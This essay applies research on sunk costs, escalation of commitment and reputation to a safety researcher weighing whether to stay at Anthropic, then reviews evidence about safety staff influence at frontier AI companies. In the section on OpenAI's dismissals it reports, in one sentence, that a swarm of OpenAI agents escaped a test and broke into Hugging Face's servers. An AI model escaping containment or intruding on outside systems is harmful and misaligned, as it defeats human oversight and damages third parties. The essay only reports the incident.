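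Researchers have found side bets hard to measure. *Time, Work and Organizational Commitment* (1980), a study of 881 hospital and bank employees, describes a long-running split between those who trace commitment to what people have invested in their role and those who see it as a return for what the organization gives them. Length of service fits either explanation, since someone ten years into a job usually has more to lose but may also have stayed because the job suits them. John Meyer and Natalie Allen argued in 1984 that earlier tests of Becker's idea had mixed up wanting to stay with needing to.

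An employee who needs to stay, for example to keep her visa, has no reason to deceive herself about the company. She can correctly say that its safety strategy is failing and still have good reason to keep her job.

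## Do public advocacy and colleagues make it harder to change course?

The researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 told her friends it was the right move. If she leaves, they will learn she has changed her mind, and they may trust her judgement less. Someone who took the same job without recommending it to anyone could leave without that risk.

In experiments, people think better of those who stick with a failing project. The evidence that people persist to make that impression is weaker, because participants in the largest test persisted about as often in private as when someone was watching. There is also some evidence that people defend other people's choices and honour other people's sunk costs, which matters for anyone who joined a company because a friend did.

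### Fear of looking incompetent

Staw thought that people want to prove their competence to others as well as to themselves. In 1979 he and Frederick Fox tested the desire to prove it to others. Business students played administrators whose policy was going badly. Fox and Staw varied whether the administrator's job was secure and whether other people strongly resisted the policy. According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, administrators with insecure jobs who also faced severe resistance were the most likely to commit more resources.

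Fox and Staw had reasoned that an administrator has more to fear from failure if it could cost her the job, or if she had pushed the policy through against opposition. The result also fits the prediction that people with secure jobs will escalate less. But the students had no real jobs to lose, and they may have been acting as they thought a threatened administrator would.

If the result carries over, the researcher will find it harder to leave if her friends argued against joining than if they agreed, because leaving would mean admitting they were right. It will also be harder if she is known mainly for advocating work inside frontier companies, since she would have little other reputation to rely on.

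### When quitting gives away bad news

In 1989 Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut modelled the kind of incentive that could lead a bank executive to extend a loan she knows is bad. Their model depends on a manager knowing something her employers don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers pick a good project 80% of the time, and the others do so 40% of the time. After a year, each manager privately learns whether her project is good. Employers see only whether she continues, and they pay her according to how likely they think she is to be skilled. If they could see the project's quality, they would estimate that chance as follows:

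- Good project: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%
- Bad project: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

If every manager with a bad project stops, employers will put the chance at 25% for anyone who stops and 67% for anyone who continues. A manager with a bad project can then look much better by continuing, so this arrangement won't last.

If all the managers continue, employers learn nothing about who is skilled, so their estimate of the chance that any one manager is skilled stays at 50%. If one manager stops, employers will infer that her project is bad and lower their estimate for her to 25%. If a skilled manager is worth $200,000 a year more than an unskilled one, stopping cuts her pay by $50,000 a year. She may well continue even if that costs the company millions.

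If her employers had seen the bad news too, their estimate would fall to 25% whatever she did, and she would gain nothing by continuing. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which the gap between what managers and others knew played a key role in when people escalated. The argument is also weaker if the project will soon fail in public, because continuing then only delays the damage to her reputation.

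Halac and Kremer (2016) also conclude from a model that a manager who cares about his reputation will run a project too long. In one version, he quits if bad news arrives early but carries on if it arrives after a certain date. By then, outsiders have taken his persistence as a sign that the project is going well, so quitting would hurt his reputation more.

The researcher's friends already know that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so she would reveal little by leaving over that. But they can't see whether managers act on her advice. If she learns that managers don't, leaving would reveal bad news that she could hide by staying. These models therefore imply that concern for her reputation will make her more reluctant to leave after private bad news than after public bad news, and perhaps more reluctant after several years than after one.

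### How observers judge people who quit

In the models, observers think less of people who quit, and several experiments support this assumption. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe one in which people rated an administrator most highly when he stuck to one course and eventually succeeded.

For *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) recruited 3,888 Americans online for three experiments and analysed answers from the 2,620 who passed checks that they understood the instructions. In the first experiment, 429 people each read a version of the radar-proof plane story in which the chief executive either finished the plane or gave it up.

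People rated the executive who persisted about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference on ability was smaller (0.18) and could have been due to chance. People also rated the persistent executive as funnier (0.29), so some of the benefit may have been general goodwill rather than a judgement about trustworthiness.

In the second experiment, 602 people received a 30-cent bonus and could send any part of it to a stranger who had supposedly made the executive's decision. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger could return some of it. People sent 60% of the bonus to strangers who had persisted and 47% to those who had quit. The difference was 29% before rounding, but only about four cents.

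The third experiment tested whether persisters deserve this trust. Participants played the executive and then decided how much of the tripled money to return. Those who persisted returned about 35% and those who quit returned 31%, a relative difference of 15% before rounding. Someone who sent 10 cents would make a small profit with a persister, who would return slightly more than 10 cents, and a small loss with a quitter, who would return slightly more than 9.

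This doesn't show that persisting makes people more trustworthy, because participants chose for themselves whether to persist. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, found that people who described themselves as reasonable were more likely to persist and also returned more money. Some people may both stay with a project and share money with a stranger because they feel an obligation to others.

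Umphres also reports that the extra trust came from people who said they would have persisted. They sent 66% of their bonus to persisters and 47% to quitters. People who would have quit sent 44% to persisters and 47% to quitters, too close to count as a difference. According to Dorison and colleagues, the evidence that people simply trust those who share their preferences is inconsistent. But if the pattern Umphres reports holds, a researcher who leaves will lose the most trust among friends who would have stayed, and perhaps none among those who would have left.

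In a separate experiment with 390 people, Umphres varied whether the company had already spent money on the plane. When it had spent $10 million, people rated an executive more competent for continuing than for stopping (4.08 against 3.46 out of 5). When it had spent nothing, they rated an executive less competent for going ahead than for declining (3.63 against 3.98). In the first case, they may have been rewarding a mistake, or they may have thought it sensible to finish a plane that needed only another $1 million.

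Even people who inherit a project may look bad if they drop it. In another of Umphres's experiments, participants divided 20 cents with a partner who had supposedly taken over the plane project after someone else started it. They gave 34% of the money to partners who continued the project and 27% to partners who stopped it. When Umphres repeated this comparison with another 622 people, the figures were 35% and 29%.

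Umphres cites a 2019 study by John and colleagues in which people thought less of someone who refused to change their mind despite incontrovertible evidence. But in a 2017 study by Kreps and colleagues, participants saw leaders who changed a moral position as more hypocritical and less effective than leaders who kept to one, even when the participants disagreed with the position. The researcher joined partly for moral reasons, and the evidence about her influence is far from incontrovertible, so her friends may judge a change of mind more harshly than they would if the evidence were clear.

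Colleagues also have practical reasons to value persistence. Researchers quoted by HKUST (2016) argue that employees are reluctant to learn things that will be useless if they leave, and that a manager known for sticking with projects can reassure them. A junior researcher may not want to spend a year learning Anthropic's internal tools for a project that her team leader might soon abandon.

The philosopher Ryan Doody argues that people can reasonably carry on because of what they have already put in, since quitting may damage their reputation as good teammates. A safety researcher's reputation is then another side bet, which gives her a reason to stay whether or not her work is making the company safer.

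### Does an audience make people persist?

If people persist in order to impress others, they should persist more often when others are watching. The third experiment by Dorison and colleagues also tested this. Some of the 1,589 participants knew that a stranger would see their decision and then choose how much money to send them. The others knew the stranger would never see it.

About 74% of participants persisted when watched and 73% when not. Given the margin of error, being watched could have lowered persistence by about 3 percentage points or raised it by about 5, so it probably didn't have a large effect but may have had a small one. When Umphres included everyone, even those who had misunderstood the instructions, the figures were 75% and 72% (*p* = 0.077).

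This is evidence against the idea that people decide whether to persist by working out how it will look. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. But people who didn't care about their reputation would also behave the same way in both conditions, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Umphres adds that participants may not have realised that persisting would earn them trust.

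The experiment also lacked the conditions that make it hard to abandon a plan one has championed. Participants had not recommended the plane to the stranger, so quitting would not have contradicted anything they had said. They would never meet the stranger, and only a few cents were at stake. The researcher's friends, by contrast, remember her advice, and one of them changed jobs because of it. A better test would have every participant recommend a project to someone, then let only some of those listeners find out whether the participant later dropped it.

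### Defending someone else's choice

People can also become committed to a plan that somebody else chose. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) proposed in *Vicarious Entrapment* that people who feel connected to whoever made the first decision will defend it almost as if they had made it themselves.

Their first experiment used Staw's appliance company. Fifty-five undergraduates took over from a student called BG, who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. Some had to imagine what BG thought and felt as he made his decision, and the others had to judge it objectively. The first group gave his division $5.29 million of the next $10 million, and the second group gave it $3.87 million.

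The instruction to be objective might have made the second group unusually strict, so the next experiment dropped it. Fifty-four students wrote about a day in the life of another student, and some had to write from his point of view. They then learned that this student, as a hiring manager, had picked someone who ran over budget and failed to win an important contract. Those who had taken his point of view gave the employee about 0.6 standard deviations more extra pay and holiday.

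In the third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone. They then took over a failing division from someone they knew nothing about. Those who had written about working with others gave it $5.45 million, compared with $3.33 million from the rest. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the division's results, as if the failure were partly theirs.

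These experiments are small, and two of the three results only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). Much larger repetitions of Staw's original experiment produced smaller effects than his, so the true effects here are probably also smaller than reported.

Christopher Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) has a much larger sample, 6,076 people in eight experiments, and points to a different cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes some of the situations participants imagined. In one, they were full after a few bites of a rich cake, and were more likely to finish their slice if a friend had paid $60 for the cake at a distant bakery than $15 at a nearby one. In another, friends had accidentally booked them two trips for the same weekend, and they were more likely to take the one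 they wanted less if it had cost the friends more.

The results did not clearly differ depending on whether a friend, a work acquaintance or a stranger had bought the cake. They also did not depend on whether anyone would see people take that spending into account, which fits the finding that being watched had little effect on persistence.

Olivola found that people honour a stranger's spending as readily as a friend's, which is hard to reconcile with Gunia and colleagues' evidence that feeling connected to someone matters. But Olivola varied the size of the cost, while Gunia and colleagues kept it the same and changed how people thought about the person who had made the decision. People might dislike wasting anyone's money and also defend those they identify with. Olivola's finding deserves more weight because it comes from far more participants, although they only imagined what they would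 do. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that earlier research had not tested the effect in actual behaviour.

### The friend who followed her

Suppose the friend who followed the researcher to Anthropic admires her. If Gunia and colleagues are right, he will want her choice to have been sound as well as his own, whereas someone who had answered an advertisement would have only their own choice to defend. This could make it harder for him to judge the company impartially, even though he has spent less time there than she has. When he hears bad news, he may ask himself how she would see it, which is close to what Gunia and colleagues told some of their participants to do.

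Olivola's results suggest that the friend might be reluctant to leave even if he didn't admire her. She may have spent weekends preparing him for interviews, and he may feel that leaving would waste her effort. In Discover's *How the Sunk Cost Fallacy Impacts Your Relationships*, Olivola points out that friends and family don't want us to suffer on their account. If she cares about him, she would presumably rather he left than stayed in a job he thought useless.

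But if he leaves after a few months, the company may take her next recommendation less seriously. He can reasonably take that future disadvantage to her into account.

The two friends may also mislead each other unintentionally. Suppose each has privately concluded that their work changes nothing. She says nothing because she persuaded him to come, and he says nothing because he doesn't want to embarrass her. Each sees the other staying and assumes the other has seen something encouraging. That assumption is wrong if people with bad news also stay, as they do in the model by Kanodia and colleagues. A third colleague may wrongly count their staying as two independent signs of confidence in the company.

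## When is it reasonable to stay after bad news?

A researcher can read bad news correctly and still be right to stay. How much she should change her mind depends on what she expected, but the decision to leave also depends on what she could do elsewhere. Because people with sound reasons and people with poor ones often make the same decision, comparing the estimates they give before and after the news is a better way to look for bias than examining the decision itself.

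People can also leave too early. Fewer studies have looked for this mistake, but it turns up in an experiment with real money.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher is 60% confident that working at Anthropic gives her real influence over safety. If it does, staying is worth 10 on some scale of good done. If it doesn't, staying is worth −2, because her presence makes the company look more careful than it is. Another job would be worth 2 in either case. If *p* is the probability that her influence is real:

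value of staying = 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2

This is more than 2 whenever *p* is above 1/3. At 0.6, staying is worth 5.2, so she should stay. She should stay even if she thinks she probably has no influence, as long as she thinks the chance that she has some is above one in three.

Now the company drops a safety commitment. She thinks the chance of this was 0.3 if her influence is real, since even influential staff lose some arguments, and 0.7 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

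*p* = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Staying is now worth 2.7, still slightly better than leaving. If the company drops a second commitment, the same calculation lowers her probability from 0.39 to 0.22. Staying is then worth only 0.6, so she should leave.

The size of each change depends on the ratio of the two chances, here 3/7, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If the ratio were 1, the news would not change her probability. Suppose a colleague starts with the same beliefs but treats each dropped commitment as weaker evidence, with a ratio of 2/3. His probability falls to 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.31, so he leaves only after the third dropped commitment. If 3/7 is the right ratio, he should have left after the second.

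But other people would be right to stay after two pieces of bad news. Someone whose skills from the job raise the value of real influence from 10 to 18 should stay as long as *p* is above 0.2. Someone who began 80% confident needs more bad news to reach the same threshold as the researcher.

| Employee | At the start | After one drop | After two | After three | Should leave below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
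| The researcher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Discounts bad news | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Has built up skills | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Started more confident | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The last three employees all stay after two dropped commitments and leave after the third. Only the one who discounts bad news is making a mistake. An observer could identify that employee from the three employees' estimates, but not from when they left.

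This works best if employees write down both chances before anything happens. Someone who wrote 0.3 and 0.7, but whose confidence then falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, is contradicting their own figures. Someone who afterwards revises the chances to 0.4 and 0.6 may have learned something about why the company dropped the commitment, or may have the evaluation bias that Schultze and colleagues found in students' ratings of expert reports. The payoffs need checking too, because an employee who wants to stay can exaggerate how much their skills are worth.

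Good news has to count too. If the company keeps a commitment that was equally in doubt, the ratio is 7/3, which exactly cancels one dropped commitment. If it drops two commitments in a single policy rewrite, dropping both may be little more evidence than dropping one.

### When the news is ambiguous

Michael Bowen treated decisions about failing projects as dilemmas in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (1987). In a journal article the same year, he argued that the feedback in escalation research was usually equivocal. People could reasonably take it as a sign either to stop or to carry on, so someone who reinvests after such feedback has not ignored a clear warning.

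Bowen describes a broader complaint in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*. When researchers compare managers with an ideal decision-maker, some of the errors they find may come from their own assumptions or methods. Bowen also helped build the simulation in which Radzicki and colleagues produced overspending without any decision error. The simulation shows that researchers studying escalation can mistake sensible behaviour for error, though it can't show how often they do.

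Staying after one ambiguous piece of bad news is reasonable, but it becomes harder to defend as the pieces add up. Suppose a researcher puts the probability that she has influence at 0.60, and each ambiguous item is only slightly more likely if she has none, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. One item lowers her probability to 0.57, a change she would hardly notice. Eleven independent items lower it to 0.32, and she should leave, although none of them was decisive. If she rounds each change down to nothing, she will still be at 0.60 after the eleventh.

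### Waiting to learn more

After two dropped commitments, the researcher is at 0.22 and leaving looks better. But suppose the company will decide within weeks whether to keep a third. If it does, she returns to 0.39, and staying is worth 2.7. If it doesn't, she leaves for the job worth 2. On her figures there is a 39% chance that the company keeps the commitment, so waiting is worth:

0.39 × 2.7 + 0.61 × 2 ≈ 2.27

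That is 0.27 more than leaving now. Economists call this gain option value. It exists because she can still leave after the decision, but might not be able to come back if she left before it. She should wait if she would lose less than 0.27 by delaying. If waiting means losing the other job, she would almost certainly lose more than that.

This argument for waiting no longer holds after a third dropped commitment. Her estimate would then be 0.11, and even if the company kept the next commitment, it would only return to 0.22. She would leave either way, so she has no reason to wait for that one decision. Anyone who says "let's see how next year goes" should be able to name something they might see next year that would change their mind.

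### What past spending can reveal

Although the standard rule is to ignore sunk costs, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that responding to them is rational in a broad range of situations, because these costs carry information, affect reputations or leave people with less money and time.

The argument from information is sound, but it can favour leaving as easily as staying. In passages that Gwern quotes, McAfee and colleagues say that a greater investment usually means success is closer, as with the airline president's nearly finished plane. But they also say that if a project is still unfinished after a given amount of spending, that is evidence about how much more it will need, so people who have spent a lot may still need to spend a lot more.

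Suppose managers take half of all staff proposals seriously and will never adopt the rest. Each proposal they take seriously has a 50% chance of adoption in any year. A new proposal then has a 25% chance of adoption in its first year. If it hasn't been adopted after one year, its chance in the next year falls to 17%, and after two years it falls to 10%. A researcher who has campaigned for a proposal for two years should therefore count that time as a reason to stop. Past effort is uninformative only if the chance of success stays the same however long someone has tried, which McAfee and colleagues call a rather special case.

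They also argue that a large loss can make a project more worth continuing. Such a loss suggests that results vary widely, so a large gain may also be possible, and someone who can quit later can wait for that gain while limiting further losses. This argument also relies on option value and has the same limit.

Staying can be reasonable for anyone with few years left to benefit from a change. An employee close to retirement may sensibly stay in a mediocre job instead of spending two years learning a new one. A safety researcher of any age is in a similar position if she expects companies to make the most important decisions within three years. Retraining would take up much of that time, but it would still leave her more useful time than staying in a job where she had no influence.

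In the models of managers who hide bad news, concern for reputation can also make persistence rational. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, is less convinced that this justifies honouring sunk costs. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one wins by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. This can work, but it becomes a very bad strategy if circumstances change.

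Forgetting could be another reason to take past costs into account. Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely propose in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that a sunk cost can remind people why they began. Someone who can't remember all her reasons for taking a job may remember that she gave up a good offer to take it, and infer that the reasons were strong. In their experiment, people with limited information about the start of a project were more likely to continue after a high initial cost. People with full information showed the opposite tendency. An employee who kept notes from 2024 needs this reminder less, and she can learn from it only what she thought before the bad news arrived.

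None of these explanations covers the letter counters who kept their lottery ticket when they could have swapped it for a better one, because their earlier work had no bearing on which ticket was better. People sometimes have good reasons to respond to sunk costs, but they also do it without those reasons.

### Redeeming past sacrifices

So far, the past has mattered only as evidence or because it changes what people can do next. The philosopher Thomas Kelly goes further in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), arguing that an action can be rational because it gives value to what someone did earlier.

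The argument starts from the fact that people can't change what happened but can affect what it meant. Ten years spent looking for a treatment mean one thing if somebody finds it in the eleventh year and another if everyone gives up in the tenth. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example from Kelly in which a person might want other people's sacrifices for a valuable goal not to be in vain. Standard decision theory doesn't prescribe what people should want, so if someone has this preference and continuing might satisfy it, that possibility is a future benefit and belongs in the calculation.

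Weatherson replies that Kelly needs a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. In 2002 the Boston Red Sox baseball team kept playing Tony Clark, who was on a $5 million salary, long after he had stopped hitting well. Playing him every day would not have redeemed the decision to sign him. Kelly often writes of "sacrifices", and Weatherson asks why those are worth redeeming when a bad signing isn't.

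Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that a later event doesn't redeem an earlier one merely because the earlier one caused it. If the researcher met her future husband in the Anthropic canteen, her time there would have led to something good, but that would hardly redeem her failure to make AI safer.

Even if Kelly is right, redemption is a weak reason to stay in a job that probably isn't working, because it comes only if the work succeeds. In the worked example, let *R* be the extra value of finding that her earlier years were not in vain. She gets it only if her influence is real, so staying is worth:

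(10 + *R*)*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.22, staying is better than leaving only if *R* is more than about 6.5, which means redeeming the past would have to be worth about two-thirds as much as all the good she could still do. That is hard to accept when the job is supposed to protect other people, whose safety matters more than whether she wasted two years. She might also redeem those years by leaving, for instance by using what she learned at the company to help a regulator write better rules.

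A more modest defence applies when neither option is clearly better. *Choices without preferences*, a paper by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie covered in an article by the business school IESE, suggests that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete. Once they have chosen, people can stick with their choice for the sake of consistency. Suppose the researcher can't rank her job against a policy job in Washington. She might move to Washington, then later take a slightly worse version of her old job because she can't rank that against the policy job either. She would end up worse off than if she had never moved. A rule of sticking with her first choice would prevent this, but it gives her no reason to stay once the evidence makes one option clearly better.

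### Leaving too early

In Chip Heath's 1995 experiments on mental budgets, people resisted going over their budget even when the next investment would bring in more than it cost. He expected them to overspend mainly when they had set no budget or found their costs hard to track. Years of effort are harder to track than money, so an employee who has set no deadline may be more likely to overstay than to leave early.

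Gwern illustrates another danger with a computer program that always overestimates new projects. It ignores sunk costs and keeps switching to whatever looks best at the moment, so it never finishes anything. The researcher could make the same mistake, because she knows her own company's faults in detail but may know the next company only from what its recruiters tell her.

Doerflinger and colleagues measured both errors in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), using a card game based on poker. In their second experiment, 49 people in Germany played 150 rounds each for a small cash bonus. A round began with 150 points. The first investment cost 50 and the second cost 100. Players who quit before the second kept 100 points, while those who made it got 300 if they won and nothing if they lost. With *q* as the chance of losing, reinvesting was the better choice when:

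300(1 − *q*) > 100, or *q* < 2/3

A player with a 60% chance of losing should carry on, because reinvesting is worth 120 points on average and quitting is worth 100. The threshold for carrying on is a one-in-three chance of success, which happens to be the same as the researcher's.

Players reinvested too often when they were likely to lose, and not often enough when they were likely to win. In some rounds a computer adviser made the first investment for them, either at random or only when their cards gave them better odds. Whatever their cards, players were most likely to reinvest when they had made the first investment themselves. This lost them points when their cards were bad, but helped when their cards were good because it kept them from quitting too soon. A third experiment, with 80 people online, gave similar results.

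The card game also complicates the case that preference explains the responsibility effect. Before playing, people said which hands they would invest in, and responsibility still mattered after the researchers took those answers into account, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had found that it didn't. But players gave only a yes or no for each hand, which doesn't show how much they liked it. They presumably made the first investment on the hands they liked most, so some of the apparent responsibility effect could still be preference. In the third experiment, players were also more likely to reinvest when the game described the results as losses. This gives some support to fear of loss as an explanation, though the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.039).

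If the pattern holds in jobs, feeling responsible for having joined a company would help keep people in jobs where they are gradually becoming influential, but also in jobs where they never will be. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of those jobs are worth keeping.

People who have quit something too early may overcorrect next time. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, asked 126 managers who develop new products to imagine running a project for a new airbag sensor. The sensor would cost another €3 million to launch, and its forecasts missed all three of the company's targets. Some managers had first read that a product launched on their advice had failed. Others had read that they had advised against launching a product and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one.

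Managers who had wrongly held back were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was 0.7 points in a second study, in which 176 American managers decided for themselves whether to launch an earlier product and then learned that they had been wrong, whichever they had chosen. They could then sell the technology behind the next project for $1.8 million or continue the project, which was worth $1.17 million, and 64% recommended continuing.

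The evidence for overcorrection is fairly weak. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the second hardly appeared until the researchers adjusted for the managers' appetite for risk and knowledge of the industry. Nickel and colleagues expected fear of regret to explain the effect, but it did so only for managers with certain personalities. Neither study included managers with no earlier failure, so we can't tell from the results whether wrongly quitting makes people persist more or wrongly persisting makes them quit sooner.

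Still, a person's history can help explain why she stays. Suppose the researcher once left another company's safety team, and six months later that company adopted everything the team had asked for. She might give Anthropic too many chances because she fears leaving too early again. Or she might have learned that companies sometimes change slowly, in which case she should give a dropped commitment less weight than someone who has never seen that happen would.

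## What evidence have safety staff had about their influence?

How much the researcher at Anthropic should change her mind depends on what her company and its rivals have done. Safety staff at these companies have done research that would have been hard to do elsewhere. There is much less evidence that they have changed decisions that cost a company a lot of money, and when a company makes the decision they wanted, outsiders can rarely tell whether the staff caused it.

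### The premise in its own sources

Anthropic published its version of the frontier-presence premise in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). A major reason the company exists, it wrote, is the belief that safety research has to use frontier systems. Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it wrote, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic added that paying to use another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need to develop models in-house to study their inner workings or retrain them.

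This argument supports having a careful company at the frontier, but it doesn't establish whether a safety researcher can change what that company does. In *Anthropic*, a page of online notes, Matuschak finds the case unpersuasive for a related reason. Founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to speed AI up, and Anthropic did not explain why they would resist those incentives or why other companies would pay attention to its safety work.

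In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks that individual staff in safety, policy and security roles can reduce risk even at a company that is making AI more dangerous overall. It says they get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside. But it also says that hoping to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take the job, and that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated the guide in August 2024, the year the researcher joined. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which is a reason to check its more favourable judgements.

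80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer page that cites works from 2026, is more emphatic. It says people at frontier companies have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and gives three examples, all from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got "meaningful clarifications and commitments", which the page doesn't specify. The other two are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* report. Both did that work after leaving OpenAI, so their careers are evidence for the value of having worked at a frontier company rather than of staying at one.

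Safety staff who hope to change the industry need more things to go right than those who hope to do better research inside a company. A company has to hire them, listen to them, give them resources and change expensive decisions on their advice, and other companies then have to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A researcher who only wants to publish useful work needs just the job and the resources, and the chance of getting both is 0.8², or 64%.

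### Jobs and a hearing

There is little doubt that the companies hire safety staff. In 2024, the 80,000 Hours guide contrasted Meta with its rivals because Meta had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. By July 2026, Meta had a director of alignment and risk, who signed the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

A safety job title doesn't guarantee safety work, though. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction roles try out for a different role. OpenAI has also reorganized, dissolving its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

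In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. In a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety. Such a change could weaken safety staff by leaving nobody to object on behalf of a whole team, or help them by moving them closer to the people who build the products, and an organization chart can't show which has happened.

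It is less clear how well companies listen to their safety staff. Weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (IT Brew, 2024) lists the heads of several safety and security teams among its members. But the committee's stated role was advisory, and its members also included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose plans it would review.

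When OpenAI insiders called for better whistleblower protection in June 2024, the company replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Until the month before, when it stopped after a public outcry, OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that the company had listened to them.

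In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. A week later, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gave both sides' accounts.

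OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done.

Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

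Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real rule about sensitive information and still enforce it more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To find out, we would need to know how OpenAI treats employees who share similar material for commercial reasons. The letter also complicates the case against the company. It expressed fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had weakened a culture that encouraged open disagreement about safety, which implies that staff could speak fairly freely before.

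In November 2026 the complaints spread beyond one company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees at several frontier companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety.

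People who talk to a reporter anonymously are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so we can't infer from the story how common these views are. An employee can also get a full hearing, lose the argument and still feel ignored. Still, so many people probably wouldn't have taken these warnings to Axios if managers had been acting on them.

### Computing power and research

OpenAI made its best-known promise of resources in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2% of the new total.

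The team reportedly never got access to that compute. 80,000 Hours describes this as a particular reason several senior members left in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

This is some of the strongest evidence against the premise, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount of compute and the person in charge of the work said publicly that safety had lost out. OpenAI could argue that it still had more than three years to deliver the compute, but it had already dissolved the team that was supposed to receive it.

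OpenAI saw its products differently. Altman had long argued that releasing AI to the public was the best way to find and correct its flaws early, and a spokesperson said in June 2024 that the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Someone who accepts Altman's argument will see releasing products as part of safety work. On that view, Leike's complaint was partly a disagreement about strategy, but that doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

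The record on research is better. By 2023 Anthropic's staff had found a mechanism that seems to account for much of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They had also published methods for provoking models into harmful answers so that developers could find the weaknesses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to more recent work, including a study of reward-seeking models and a risk report from August 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no figure that anyone could check.

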